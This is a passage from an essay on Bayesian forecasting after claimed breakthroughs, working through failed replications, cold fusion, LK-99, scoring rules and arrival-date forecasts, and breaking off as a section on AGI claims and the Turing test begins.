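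A conflict with accepted science is often the most important feature of an announcement, but how much it should lower the estimated probability depends on how thoroughly scientists have tested the accepted view. *Replicability of Experiment* (Norton, 2015) describes two cases with different outcomes. In one, doctors in the early 1980s blamed stomach ulcers on stress and spicy food, and thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported a bacterium in ulcer patients, *The Lancet* could not find reviewers who believed them. A colleague repeated the work, the journal published it, and by 1987 groups around the world had confirmed the link.

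In 1925 Dayton Miller, the president of the American Physical Society, reported that he had detected the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium once thought to carry light. His result contradicted relativity. Miller had one of the most sensitive instruments of its type and had taken elaborate precautions, but Einstein saw "practically no likelihood" that he was right and suspected an undiscovered error. Einstein's doubt was justified because many separate experiments supported relativity, whereas the belief about stomach acid was a plausible inference that hardly anyone had checked.

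Norton thinks that scientists also rejected cold fusion mainly because it conflicted with nuclear physics, and that the US government panel's tally of positive and negative heat experiments was by itself a poor reason to dismiss such an important effect. He concludes that no general rule, including Bayes' rule, determines how strong the evidence from a replication is. Belew (2025), in *Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction*, objects that scientists use replication to decide which background facts to trust in the first place. A forecaster can accept both points and still use Bayes' rule to combine likelihood ratios, but someone who knows the field has to supply those ratios.

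### What a failed replication is worth

A failed replication multiplies the odds by:

(1 − power) ÷ (1 − false-success rate)

The top line is the chance of failing if the claim is true, and the bottom line is the chance of failing if it is false. The table below starts from 4 percent and shows the effect of four independent failures when the false-success rate is 5 percent.

| Power of each attempt | One failure multiplies the odds by | Four failures multiply them by | New probability |
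|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 2.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.031 | 0.13% |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.002 | 0.008% |

Four failed attempts to replicate a result lower the odds that the announcement is true about 32-fold if each attempt had a power of 0.6, but only halve them if the power was 0.2. A headline about four failed attempts is therefore hard to interpret without a rough idea of their power.

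A test can look sound and still have little chance of detecting a real effect. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026), a history of cold fusion by three people sympathetic to it, repeats the complaint that a well-known failed test at MIT used only one cathode, although Fleischmann and Pons reportedly said that only 10 to 20 percent of theirs produced excess heat. If the true figure was 15 percent, a laboratory would need to test ten cathodes to have an 80 percent chance of seeing the effect. But if each cathode also has a 5 percent chance of a false success, ten of them have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one. A positive result would then only double the odds that the effect is real, so an intermittent effect is as hard to confirm as it is to refute.

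Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the attempts fail independently, but they don't if every laboratory follows the same recipe and it lacks a vital step. Suppose that even a true claim has a 50 percent chance of coming with a useless recipe, and that a good recipe gives each laboratory an 80 percent chance of reproducing the result. Treating four failures as independent would cut the odds that the claim is true about sevenfold, when they should only be halved. Another 50 failures with the same recipe would hardly lower the odds further, because a useless recipe would explain those too. Testing the original team's sample would be far more informative.

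The psychologist Jason Mitchell (2014) argues that "there is nothing to be learned from a failed replication", since the most likely reason for any failure is that the experimenters made a mistake. In the formula, this means that power is no higher than the false-success rate. That may be true when beginners attempt a difficult experiment, but it's implausible generally. Laboratories often repeat real effects, as they did with the copper-oxide superconductors. Experimenters also make mistakes that produce successes, so Mitchell's argument would undermine many original findings as well as the failures to repeat them.

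### Early successes and videos

A successful replication multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the replication's power divided by its false-success rate. With a power of 0.6 and a false-success rate of 5 percent, the odds are multiplied by 12, which raises a probability of 4 percent to about 32 percent. But this calculation only works for a laboratory that the forecaster was following before it had a result. If 50 laboratories try to repeat a false claim, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will appear to succeed. News that at least one laboratory has confirmed the claim then has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.09.

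When dozens of people are baking samples of a claimed superconductor and holding them over magnets, someone will probably film a flake that tilts, whether or not any flake superconducts. People whose flakes don't move rarely post videos.

The remedy is to count attempts as well as successes. Suppose 20 laboratories, each with a power of 0.4, have tried and three report success. The three successes alone would multiply the odds by 8 × 8 × 8, or 512. Each of the 17 failures multiplies the odds by 0.63, so all 20 results together cut the odds to about a fifth of what they were. In the first weeks, most of the laboratories that failed will not have said so, so a forecaster has to estimate how many there are.

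The false-success rate matters as much as power here, and 5 percent would be much too low for the cold fusion experiments. At that rate, and a power of 0.4, the panel's five positive and 13 negative heat results would have made cold fusion about 80 times more likely. If sloppy calorimetry produced false heat a quarter of the time, the same results would have made it somewhat less likely. The panel's detailed criticisms of the positive experiments were therefore more important than the tally. Even five positive results in a hundred experiments could all be mistaken, since a 5 percent error rate would produce about that many if cold fusion didn't exist.

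Statistical significance accounts only for chance, so a highly significant result can still be wrong. Repeating a measurement with a badly calibrated instrument can produce the same wrong answer each time while making the result look more significant.

### Finding the ordinary cause

Identifying an ordinary cause usually lowers the odds more than another failed replication does, because a failed replication leaves the original results unexplained. Suppose the original measurements had a likelihood ratio of 10 because nobody knew how an ordinary material could produce them. If a chemist then shows that a common impurity produces the same curve at the same temperature, as copper sulfide did for LK-99, that ratio drops to about 1 and the odds fall tenfold. A single failed replication with a power of 0.6 would cut the odds by a little more than half.

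The discovery also makes later successes weaker evidence. Anyone who follows the recipe will make the impurity too, so the false-success rate for that measurement might rise from 5 percent to 90 percent. Another laboratory's report of the same sudden drop in resistance would then add almost no support for the claim.

An ordinary cause can explain away a claimed breakthrough only if it was present in the original experiment and large enough to produce the result. A list of things that might have gone wrong is much weaker evidence against the claim. Einstein could only guess at the source of Miller's error, and it was 1955 before other physicists reanalysed the data and attributed the error to uneven temperatures around the apparatus. Nobody has found one ordinary cause for all the reports of excess heat in cold fusion cells, which is probably part of why the argument has lasted so long.

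### Excuses for failure

Supporters of a claim often say that failed replications lacked some special condition, such as enough deuterium in the palladium for cold fusion. Norman Ramsey's preamble to the government panel's report on cold fusion warned that anyone could discount a good negative experiment as "merely not working for unknown reasons".

An excuse like this does weaken the evidence from each failure, but it also narrows the claim. An effect that exists *and* needs a special condition is less probable than an effect that exists. Suppose a forecaster's initial 4 percent consists of 3.6 points for an effect that competent laboratories can usually reproduce and 0.4 points for one that needs a condition nobody will meet by accident. Four failures at a power of 0.6 reduce the 3.6 points to about 0.11 and leave the 0.4 unchanged. The total falls to about 0.5 percent, nearly four-fifths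 of which is now the version with the special condition. Its supporters can fairly say that no experiment has refuted this version, but they can't assign it the original 4 percent, because its probability was 0.4 percent before anyone ran a test.

An excuse can recover some of this if it leads to a successful prediction that could easily have failed. Messinger and colleagues recount that in 1993, American and Japanese groups reported that excess heat almost always appeared once there were more than 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. If that had been right, reliable demonstrations should have followed within a few years, but they had not by the time of the government's 2004 review.

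Messinger and colleagues also argue that most of the 1989 experiments were not replications at all, since Fleischmann and Pons had not published a full protocol. They know of only one exact replication, by a French group in 1996, which reported excess heat of up to 5 percent below 70 °C and up to 150 percent at boiling point. (Boiling is also where this kind of calorimetry is hardest, because water that splashes out of the cell can pass for steam.)

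This is an equally good reason to assign the 1989 failures less power and to discount the 1989 successes, which also came from improvised set-ups. Messinger and colleagues make the same objection to Google's later programme, and it would apply to almost any negative result while the protocol remains incomplete. If nobody can properly test a claim, its odds stay where they started, and the starting odds for cold fusion were very low.

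### The reputation trap

Huw Price, a philosopher of science who co-wrote that history, thinks that scientists have been unable to weigh the evidence on cold fusion fairly. He argued this in *My Dinner with Andrea* (2015), an essay in the magazine *Aeon* named after Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor. He reprinted and extended the essay in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022).

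Price says that cold fusion is stuck in a "reputation trap". Any scientist who takes the subject seriously may look like a crank, so scientists ignore new positive results. When asked why, they cite the failed replications of 1989. Price calls this circular, because a failure to replicate can justify only a provisional rejection, and new positive results should reopen the question. He doesn't think theory can justify ignoring them either, since the physicists he has asked say that nuclear reactions at low temperatures are very unlikely rather than impossible.

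He has some evidence that the trap exists. In 1990 an editor at *Nature* wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner. Julian Schwinger, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on quantum theory, submitted a paper proposing a mechanism for cold fusion and resigned from the American Physical Society over what he described as the reviewers' contempt.

The biologist Jerry Coyne replied to Price in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015) that scientists had rushed to test the claim when it was new, and that the failures since then, combined with the theoretical objections, were enough to reject it. He also disagreed with Price about the incentives, since the first person to confirm cold fusion would win a Nobel Prize. He added that nobody had detected the gamma rays he expected from fusion. The absence of neutrons is a stronger objection,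 since ordinary deuterium fusion rarely produces gamma rays.

Price and Coyne can both be right about the incentives. A Nobel Prize is attractive to someone who gives cold fusion a 10 percent chance, but the risk of embarrassment matters more to someone who gives it one chance in a thousand. So most physicists' lack of interest is weaker evidence against cold fusion than it seems, and a forecaster should give it a likelihood ratio fairly close to 1. But correcting for the reputation trap can't produce evidence in favour of cold fusion. It also doesn't affect the results of people who did investigate, including the roughly 30 researchers whom Google paid to do so.

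Price also suggests that a 5 percent chance should be enough to earn serious attention, because wrongly dismissing a source of cheap, clean energy would be a disaster, while a wasted investigation costs little. If anything, this threshold is too high, since a decisive $1 million test of something worth $1 billion would break even at a probability of 0.1 percent. But high stakes are a reason to fund experiments, not evidence that they will succeed, so a forecaster can put the probability that cold fusion works well below 1 percent and still want someone to test it.

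Price's own probabilities were far above 5 percent. He had bet several critics, at long odds, that within three years either Rossi or a Californian company called Brillouin Energy would produce fairly convincing evidence of excess heat. In March 2019 he conceded that Rossi had not, and that there was evidence of dishonesty. Coyne had already cited a physicist's complaint that Rossi handled the fuel himself during a supposedly independent test. But Price still thought it "greatly more likely than not" that Brillouin had what it claimed. A few months later three physicists judged the bets and ruled against him, although they were more sympathetic to the idea that the field deserved attention.

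In 2022 he gave at least an 80 percent chance that the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that had published a timeline of increasingly powerful devices, were true. He reasoned that the timeline had to be accurate, mistaken or dishonest. He thought dishonesty extremely unlikely and put the chance of error below 20 percent. Listing the alternatives is sensible, but 20 percent is much too low for error in a field where it has been so common. The Japanese business press had reported that the company would have a product on the market in 2023. In early 2026, Messinger and colleagues were still discussing a working prototype reactor as something that Clean Planet or a rival might one day release.

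### Can anyone know that a test was competent?

All of these calculations need an estimate of statistical power. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 1985 that scientists looking for something new have no neutral way to estimate it. His main example was Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. Physicists who built their own detectors and saw nothing could conclude that Weber was wrong or that their detectors were bad. To decide, they needed to know whether a good detector would have seen waves, which was the question in dispute.

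Collins called this the experimenter's regress. *Experimenter's Regress* (Voleti, 2021) quotes him as saying that a good detector is one that gets the correct outcome, but that "we don't know what the correct outcome is" until we have built a good detector. He concluded that the experiments alone could not have settled the argument over Weber, and that physicists' judgements of one another helped to end it.

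Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher who became the best-known critic of this view, replied that scientists can test a detector without knowing whether the disputed effect exists. Weber's rivals fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and checked that the pulses showed up in the data. They also found mistakes in Weber's work that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of gravitational waves. For example, Weber had reported that his detector and another group's picked up signals at the same moments, but the clocks for the two recordings were about four hours apart.

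Weber could answer that real waves might not resemble the test pulses. The teams behind LIGO, the observatory that later detected gravitational waves, dealt with this worry more thoroughly. In 2010 a few members secretly added a realistic fake signal to the data. Their colleagues found it and drafted a paper before learning it was fake. By the time a real signal arrived in 2015, physicists had good evidence that the detectors and the analysis worked.

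Franklin's reply is convincing for instruments, but power also depends on whether the laboratory creates the right conditions. If it has a 30 percent chance of creating them, and its instruments then have a 90 percent chance of registering the effect, the power is 27 percent. The 90 percent estimate is fairly reliable because a chemist can calibrate a calorimeter with a heater, and a physicist can calibrate a neutron counter with a neutron source. But nobody can check the 30 percent estimate for a cold fusion cell without first having a cell that works. Collins's regress is therefore a real problem for cold fusion. It was a much smaller problem for LK-99, because X-rays could show whether a laboratory had made the right crystal.

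A forecaster who is unsure of the power should use a range of values. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all four failed attempts had a power of 0.6 and a 50% chance that all four had a power of 0.2. The forecaster should average the chance of four failures across the two cases, which lowers the odds that the announcement is true by a factor of a little under four. Using the average power of 0.4 would lower them by a factor of about six, which is too much.

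### The cost of being wrong

Suppose one forecaster gives a new claim a 4 percent chance of being true, based on the rates at the beginning of this section, and another gives it 45 percent, which is about where some LK-99 markets peaked. The table shows their penalties under the Brier rule and the logarithmic rule, where lower is better. The logarithmic penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

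| Forecast | Brier, claim false | Brier, claim true | Logarithmic, claim false | Logarithmic, claim true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.002 | 0.922 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| 45% | 0.203 | 0.303 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

If the claim is false, the sceptic scores better than the enthusiast by 0.20 on the Brier rule and 0.56 on the logarithmic rule, but if it is true, the sceptic scores worse by 0.62 and 2.42. The sceptic therefore loses about three or four times as much on a true claim as the enthusiast loses on a false one, which can make 45 percent look like the safer answer.

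The enthusiast's forecast of 45 percent scores worse than the sceptic's 4 percent because false claims are so much more common than true ones. With odds of 1 to 25, a typical run of 26 announcements contains one true claim. Over that run, the Brier penalties total 0.96 for the sceptic and 5.4 for the enthusiast, and the logarithmic penalties total 4.2 and 15.7. The enthusiast's forecast would be the better one only if the real chance of a claim being true were above 24.5 percent under the Brier rule, or above about 19 percent under the logarithmic rule.

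The sceptic's advantage doesn't depend on having the rates exactly right. If 10 percent of such claims were true, a forecast of 4 percent would have an average logarithmic penalty only 0.03 higher than the ideal forecast of 10 percent, while a forecast of 45 percent would have a penalty 0.29 higher than the ideal.

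## Revising a forecast of the arrival date after a claim fails

Most announcements of a long-sought breakthrough are false, so forecasters usually have to reconsider the arrival date after a claim fails. Suppose a forecaster gives a breakthrough a 20 percent chance of arriving within ten years, a 50 percent chance of arriving later and a 30 percent chance of never arriving. If someone then announces that it has arrived and the announcement is true, the probability of arrival within ten years rises to 100 percent. If the announcement is false and carries no other information, all three probabilities stay the same.

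The forecast on the day of the announcement is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by the probability that the claim is true. If that probability is 5 percent, the chance that the breakthrough arrives within ten years is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 20, or 24 percent, and the chance that it never arrives is 0.95 × 30, or 28.5 percent.

| Situation | Within ten years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
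| Before the claim | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Claim given 5% | 24% | 47.5% | 28.5% |
| Claim given 45% | 56% | 27.5% | 16.5% |
| Claim refuted | 20% | 50% | 30% |

When the claim fails, the forecaster who gave it a 45 percent chance of being true has to raise the probability of "never" from 16.5 to 30 percent. This only undoes the reduction made when the claim appeared, though nearly doubling the probability can feel like learning that the problem is much harder than it seemed.

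### The average of later forecasts

A forecast should equal the probability-weighted average of the forecasts that the same person expects to hold later. In the 45 percent case, the probability of "never" has a 45 percent chance of falling to zero and a 55 percent chance of returning to 30 percent. The average is 0.55 × 30, or 16.5 percent, which matches the current forecast.

Forecasters often break this rule. Suppose someone gives a claim that AGI has arrived a 5 percent chance of being true. They put the chance that AGI will never arrive at about 30 percent, and expect to raise it to 50 percent if the claim fails. If the claim is true, the chance of "never" drops to zero, so the average of their later forecasts is 0.95 × 50, or 47.5 percent. Either they should be at 47.5 percent already, or the failure doesn't justify going to 50.

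Under the rule, a forecast can be more likely to fall than to rise. If a claim has a 5 percent chance of being true, the probability of arrival within ten years will fall from 24 to 20 percent 19 times in 20, and rise to 100 percent the other time. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that this asymmetry is normal, especially for questions with a deadline. If an event could happen at any time, the chance that it happens before a fixed date falls a little each day it doesn't happen, so a forecaster can keep lowering the number without being slow to update.

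Manifold's market *Will room-temperature and -pressure superconductivity be achieved before 2030?* stood at 18 percent in late 2024 and 8 percent a year later. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, 18 percent with five years left should become about 15 percent with four years left. The lost year therefore explains less than a third of the fall. The rest may mean little, since few people trade in this market.

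A forecaster's probabilities can also move too much in total. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. For a yes-or-no question that eventually gets an answer, a rational forecaster who starts at probability p should expect total movement of p × (1 − p). For the 20 percent chance of arrival within ten years, that is 0.16. Going from 20 to 56 percent and back adds 0.26, which is more movement from one failed claim than the forecaster should expect over the whole decade. Going from 20 to 24 percent and back adds only 0.0032, so it would take 50 such episodes to reach 0.16.

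Repeated large swings are better evidence of irrationality than a single one, which can happen when a rational forecaster gets misleading evidence. Augenblick and Rabin applied the measure to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved about 20 percent more than the forecasters' gain in certainty justified.

### When the failure closes off a route

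A failed claim provides other information if the forecast partly depended on the method that failed. Suppose a quarter of the ten-year share, 5 of its 20 points, rested on one family of materials, and the tests rule out the whole family. The forecaster removes those 5 points, which leaves 15, 50 and 30. These add up to 95, so dividing each by 0.95 gives a new forecast of about 16, 53 and 32, which add up to 101 because of rounding.

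In this case the announcement may not have been good news in the first place. If the forecaster gave the claim a 5 percent chance, and it was the only way the family could succeed, the average on the day of the announcement was 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 15.8, or 20 percent. That forecast already included 5 points for this family, and the announcement meant only that the family would soon be tested.

The calculation changes if the same family also supplied some of the later arrivals. Removing a quarter of both arrival shares leaves 15 for arrival within ten years, 37.5 for later arrival and 30 for "never", or about 18%, 45% and 36% after rescaling. The ten-year and "never" shares are both higher than if only early arrivals had been removed, because fewer later arrivals remain.

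Failures rarely eliminate so much. *Hopes fade for 'room-temperature superconductor' LK-99, but quantum zero-resistance research continues* (Monash Lens, 2023) explains that physicists can't yet predict with any certainty which new materials will superconduct at higher temperatures, and that they find many superconductors by luck. Before July 2023, hardly anyone's date forecast had depended on copper-doped lead apatite, the type of material LK-99 is, so LK-99's failure eliminated almost nothing those forecasts relied on. The article says there is "no reason to think" that a room-temperature superconductor is impossible.

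How much a failed claim should change a forecast also depends on what the forecast is about. The failure of palladium cells in 1989 removed most of the reason to expect fusion at room temperature, but it gave little reason to change forecasts for fusion power stations, which nearly everyone expected to use hot gases or lasers.

### Do false claims cluster before a real arrival?

False announcements could also be evidence that the real arrival is near. As a field gets close to its goal, more people try, more of them think they have succeeded, and some are wrong. Suppose false claims are twice as common in the decade before a real arrival as at other times. A false claim then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of arrival within ten years. The forecaster doubles the 20 points on that outcome to 40, leaves the other two at 50 and 30, and divides by the total of 120 to get about 33/42/25. The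 probability of arrival within ten years is then about 33%, up from 20% before the claim.

Clustering can easily outweigh the loss of a route. If the failure also removes a quarter of the ten-year share, the combined result is about 27/45/27. The two effects would cancel exactly if false claims were only a third more common before an arrival.

A forecaster who raises the probability of a near arrival after each false claim must also lower it as time passes without one. Suppose false claims normally come at a rate of 0.5 a year, but at 1 a year in the decade before an arrival. Each claim then doubles the odds of an arrival within ten years, and each year of waiting multiplies them by about 0.61, because there would probably have been more claims if an arrival were near. If there is one false claim in two years, which is the normal rate, the odds are multiplied by 2 × 0.61 × 0.61, or about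 0.74, and the probability of an arrival within ten years falls from 20 percent to between 15 and 16 percent.

The history of powered flight seems at first to support clustering, because several rivals supposedly flew only a few years before the Wright brothers did in December 1903. The table lists four of the best-known cases.

| Inventor | Supposed achievement | When the public claim appeared |
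|---|---|---|
| Clément Ader, France | A flight of 300 metres in 1897 | 1906 |
| Gustave Whitehead, United States | A flight in 1901 | 1901 |
| Karl Jatho, Germany | Controlled flights in 1903 | 1907 |
| Samuel Langley, United States | A machine able to fly in 1903 | 1914 |

Earlier cases are further apart in time. A French machine briefly left the ground after running down a ramp in 1874, a Russian one did much the same in 1884, and Ader's steam-powered Éole made a short uncontrolled hop in 1890.

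The third column undermines the pattern. Only Whitehead's claim was public before the Wrights flew. More than a hundred newspapers carried the story, though most aviation historians reject it. Ader went public after other Frenchmen had begun to fly, and in 1910 the French war ministry published a report that refuted his claim to have flown in 1897. Langley never claimed success. The Smithsonian Institution, which he had led, made the claim for him after his death, based on short flights by a modified version of his machine.

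A forecaster in the autumn of 1903 would therefore have known of one widely reported false claim from the past few years, not four. Most of the four emerged after the first successful flight, when there was credit to fight over. There were also more serious attempts in the last years before that flight, including Langley's two crashes and a seaplane in Austria that moved well on the water but could not take off. Attempts may be a better sign than announcements that a breakthrough is near.

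Other fields also provide little support for clustering. The false report of stem cells from a cloned human embryo came nine years before the real achievement, which is consistent with clustering. But Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves came more than four decades before a real detection, and Argentina's claim of controlled fusion came 71 years before ignition. Failed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appeared every year before the computer-checked proof of November 2026, so a failed proof in any particular year was no sign that a real one was near. These few famous cases can't rule out a modest effect. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 would be easier to defend than 2, and would move the forecast only to about 23/48/29.

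### Money, reputation and the passing years

A failed claim can affect when the breakthrough arrives, as well as provide evidence about the date. If funders lose interest and good researchers avoid the subject, the breakthrough will probably come later, even though it is as possible as before.

Suppose a failure halves the work on a problem for ten years, and that this halves the chance of success in each year. The chance of success within ten years then falls from 20 to about 11 percent. If the missing work is only postponed, nearly all of the difference belongs under "later", and the forecast becomes 11 percent within ten years, 59 percent later and 30 percent never. Raising "never" instead would mistake a shortage of money for evidence that the goal is impossible. Publicity can also increase the work, and a 50 percent increase would give a forecast of about 28/42/30.

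Cold fusion probably comes closest to the pessimistic case, since its institute in Utah closed and working on the subject became bad for a physicist's career. Superconductivity was already a large field with many other projects, and the failure of the LK-99 claim doesn't seem to have stopped them. In 2026, *The path to room temperature superconductivity* set out a research agenda and identified six ways of controlling a superconductor that need more work, including pressure and light.

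A forecaster who expects a failure to cost the field money should include that expected loss in the forecast on the day of the announcement. Otherwise, later forecasts will, on average, be lower than that day's forecast.

The probability that a breakthrough will never arrive rises as time passes without it, whatever anyone announces. Suppose a forecast gives 20 percent to arrival within ten years, 50 percent to "later" and 30 percent to "never". If ten years pass without an arrival, "later" rises to 62.5 percent and "never" to 37.5 percent. These increases come from the ten years without an arrival, even if there were five false claims in that time. A forecaster who attributes the rise in "never" to the false claims, and then lowers the forecast again because the decade was disappointing, counts the same evidence twice.

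### Why the next announcement loses more

Repeated false alarms should reduce trust in the next announcement much more than they reduce belief that the breakthrough will eventually arrive. Before anyone examines a new claim, the odds that it is true are the rate of true announcements divided by the rate of false ones. More false alarms lower those odds directly, but they are weak evidence about how often real discoveries happen.

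A gamma distribution is a convenient way to express uncertainty about a rate, because its two parameters behave like a record of past observations. A distribution with shape 1 and rate 2 is roughly the opinion of someone who has seen one false claim in two years. Its mean is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5 a year. To update it, the forecaster adds the number of new claims to the shape and the number of years to the rate:

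new mean = (shape + new claims) ÷ (rate + years)

If six false claims are made in the next five years, the estimated rate of false claims rises to (1 + 6) ÷ (2 + 5), or 1.0 a year. With true discoveries at 0.02 a year, the starting odds that the next claim is true fall from 1:25 to 1:50, or from a probability of about 4 percent to about 2 percent.

Five years without a discovery should also lower the 0.02 slightly. If that rate is based on one discovery in 50 years, it becomes one in 55, or about 0.018. The false alarms have halved the odds that the next claim is true, and the wait has lowered them by about a tenth. If half of the probability assigned to arrival within ten years was for the first five, the wait also raises the probability of "never" from 30 to about 33 percent, which the false alarms don't affect.

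The size of the update depends on how sure the forecaster was. A forecaster whose initial estimate was as firm as if they had watched for 20 years and counted ten false claims would also start with a mean of 0.5 a year. The same six claims would raise their estimate only to 0.64, and the odds that the next claim is true would fall to about 1 to 32.

The estimated rate of announcements also depends on which ones count. Between mid-2018 and the end of 2023, there were at least six announcements of room-temperature superconductivity, involving silver particles in gold, Dias's two materials, LK-99, graphite, and a material patented by the American company Taj Quantum. No independent group has confirmed any of them. Few people outside the field noticed the claims about silver, graphite or the patented material. Counting only LK-99 and Dias's two claims gives (1 + 3) ÷ (2 + 5), or 0.57 a year,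 which is barely an increase. A forecaster should count past claims by the same standard of prominence that the next claim will have to meet.

Physicists reacted roughly as this calculation suggests. When the LK-99 preprint appeared, Physics World attributed some of their scepticism to recent retractions and allegations of misconduct in the field. Traders on Manifold also distinguished between the next claim and the goal. The market *Has Taj Quantum invented a room-temperature, ambient-pressure superconductor?* has stood at 2 percent, while *Will we get room temperature superconductors before 2040?* stood at 55 percent in mid-2025. The second figure looks too high, but it doesn't suggest that traders had given up.

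False alarms delay belief in a real discovery, but only a little if other laboratories can test it. A good replication with a likelihood ratio of 12 would raise the probability of a claim from 2 percent to about 19 percent, and a second, independent one would raise it to about 74 percent. Starting from 4 percent, the same two results would raise it to 85 percent.

### What research on warnings shows

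Psychologists have mostly studied false alarms about dangerous weather, where people who ignore a warning can die. The fear is that people will stop responding after enough false alarms, like the villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf."

The evidence is mixed. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a University of Washington experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which participants decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice. False alarms made them less willing to follow advice. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than slightly reducing the number of false alarms did. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing by the UCL Warning Research Centre, also concludes that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective at prompting action over time.

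About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, but *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 residents of the Southeast, found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents overestimated how accurate warnings were, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate did not correlate with the real one. People who hadn't noticed the false alarms could hardly have lost trust because of them, so the survey is weak evidence about how an attentive forecaster would react.

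Taking shelter also isn't a direct measure of belief. If one warning in four is right and a basement is nearby, going downstairs is sensible even for someone who expects nothing to happen.

The comparison with breakthroughs is limited because false warnings don't make anyone doubt that tornadoes exist, since everyone has seen the damage. A room-temperature superconductor is something nobody has seen, so it's much easier to go from thinking the announcements are unreliable to thinking the breakthrough will never happen.

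### Chasing claims and writing off the goal

Forecasters can err by moving the expected arrival date much earlier whenever someone claims a breakthrough. They can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the goal as unreachable after a few claims have failed.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Chasing fits this pattern, because an untested announcement is usually weak evidence and a good refutation is strong. People with this habit would move their forecasts too far on the first day and move them back too slowly afterwards.

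In a famous case of writing off the goal, The New York Times suggested in October 1903 that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. Langley's aircraft had first fallen into the Potomac two days earlier, and the Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. Although Langley had made a failed attempt, not a false announcement, the newspaper reasoned the same way, treating the failure of one prominent machine as evidence about every possible machine, including those it did not know about.

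Raising a forecast too far in response to a claim is more embarrassing than writing off the goal after the claim fails, but writing off the goal can hurt a forecaster's score more because the error lasts longer. Suppose two forecasters estimate every week the chance that the breakthrough will arrive within the following ten years. While a claim is being tested, the first says 56 percent when the right answer is 24. Under the Brier rule, the expected extra penalty for each forecast is the square of the difference, 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.10. If the claim fails after three weeks, as LK-99 did, and the forecaster then corrects the error, the total is about 0.31. The second forecaster gives up after the failure and says 2 percent every week for a decade, when the right answer is still 20. The extra penalty is only about 0.03 per forecast, but it adds up to about 17, roughly 55 times the first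 forecaster's total.

Someone who believed ten claims in ten years would lose less in total than someone who decided after the first that the goal was unreachable. But the person who believed every claim might do more damage in other ways, for example by buying shares on the day of each announcement.

### The forecast for a room-temperature superconductor

Metaculus' *When will room-temperature and -pressure superconductivity be achieved?* (2023) requires someone to demonstrate a superconductor between −5 and 105 °C at roughly normal atmospheric pressure. It also requires an initial paper and a successful replication in a reputable peer-reviewed journal, and the replication's publication date counts as the arrival date. A true discovery could therefore be a year or more old before the question resolves.

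The median among the community's 69 forecasters is now October 2052. Practical use seems even further away, since Metaculus' *Will a room-temperature and ambient-pressure superconductor be used in a commercial application* gives it only a 0.3 percent chance before 2030.

The whole distribution is more useful than the median. In mid-2025, Metaculus gave a 25 percent chance of arrival before September 2035 and a 23.3 percent chance of arrival after 2080 or never, leaving about 52 percent for the years between. These shares happen to be fairly close to the invented 20/50/30 forecast, although some of the 23.3 percent is for arrival after 2080 rather than never.

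These forecasts can't show how LK-99's failure changed expectations. Metaculus opened the question on 1 August 2023, when excitement about LK-99 was near its peak, so it has no forecasts from before the claim. An undated but probably early version of the forecast has a median of February 2049, with a quarter of the probability before October 2034 and 21.8 percent after 2080. If it is early, the median has since moved three years and eight months later. Much of that shift could come from the passage of time alone, because a forecaster who sees the same chance of success in every future year should move the median one year later for each year without success.

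The forecast's stability isn't very impressive either. The median was November 2051 in mid-2025 and September 2052 in another Metaculus snapshot, but the number of forecasters has stayed between 67 and 69, so few new people have joined. Those who answered in 2023 may not have looked at the question since, and they have little reason to, because most will wait decades for a score.

Real progress on critical temperatures should affect this forecast more than another unconfirmed announcement would. UC Davis' *A New Road Map to Room Temperature Superconductors* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers squeezed a copper oxide containing mercury to 300,000 times atmospheric pressure, then quickly released the pressure. The material continued to superconduct at normal pressure for up to two weeks, at temperatures up to 151 K (−122 °C), 18 degrees higher than before. The lowest temperature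 that would count on Metaculus is another 117 degrees higher.

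## Claims that artificial general intelligence has arrived

AI researchers do not broadly agree on what a system would have to do to count as AGI. This makes claims of AGI harder to settle by testing than claims of a room-temperature superconductor, where physicists broadly agree on the requirements. Since 2014, people have announced several times that machines have reached some form of human-level intelligence. Critics have often accepted the measurements behind these claims but rejected the conclusion.

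### The Turing test and the first claims of AGI

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a person exchanging typed messages could tell a machine from a human. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and a third of the judges took it for a human after five minutes of typed conversation.

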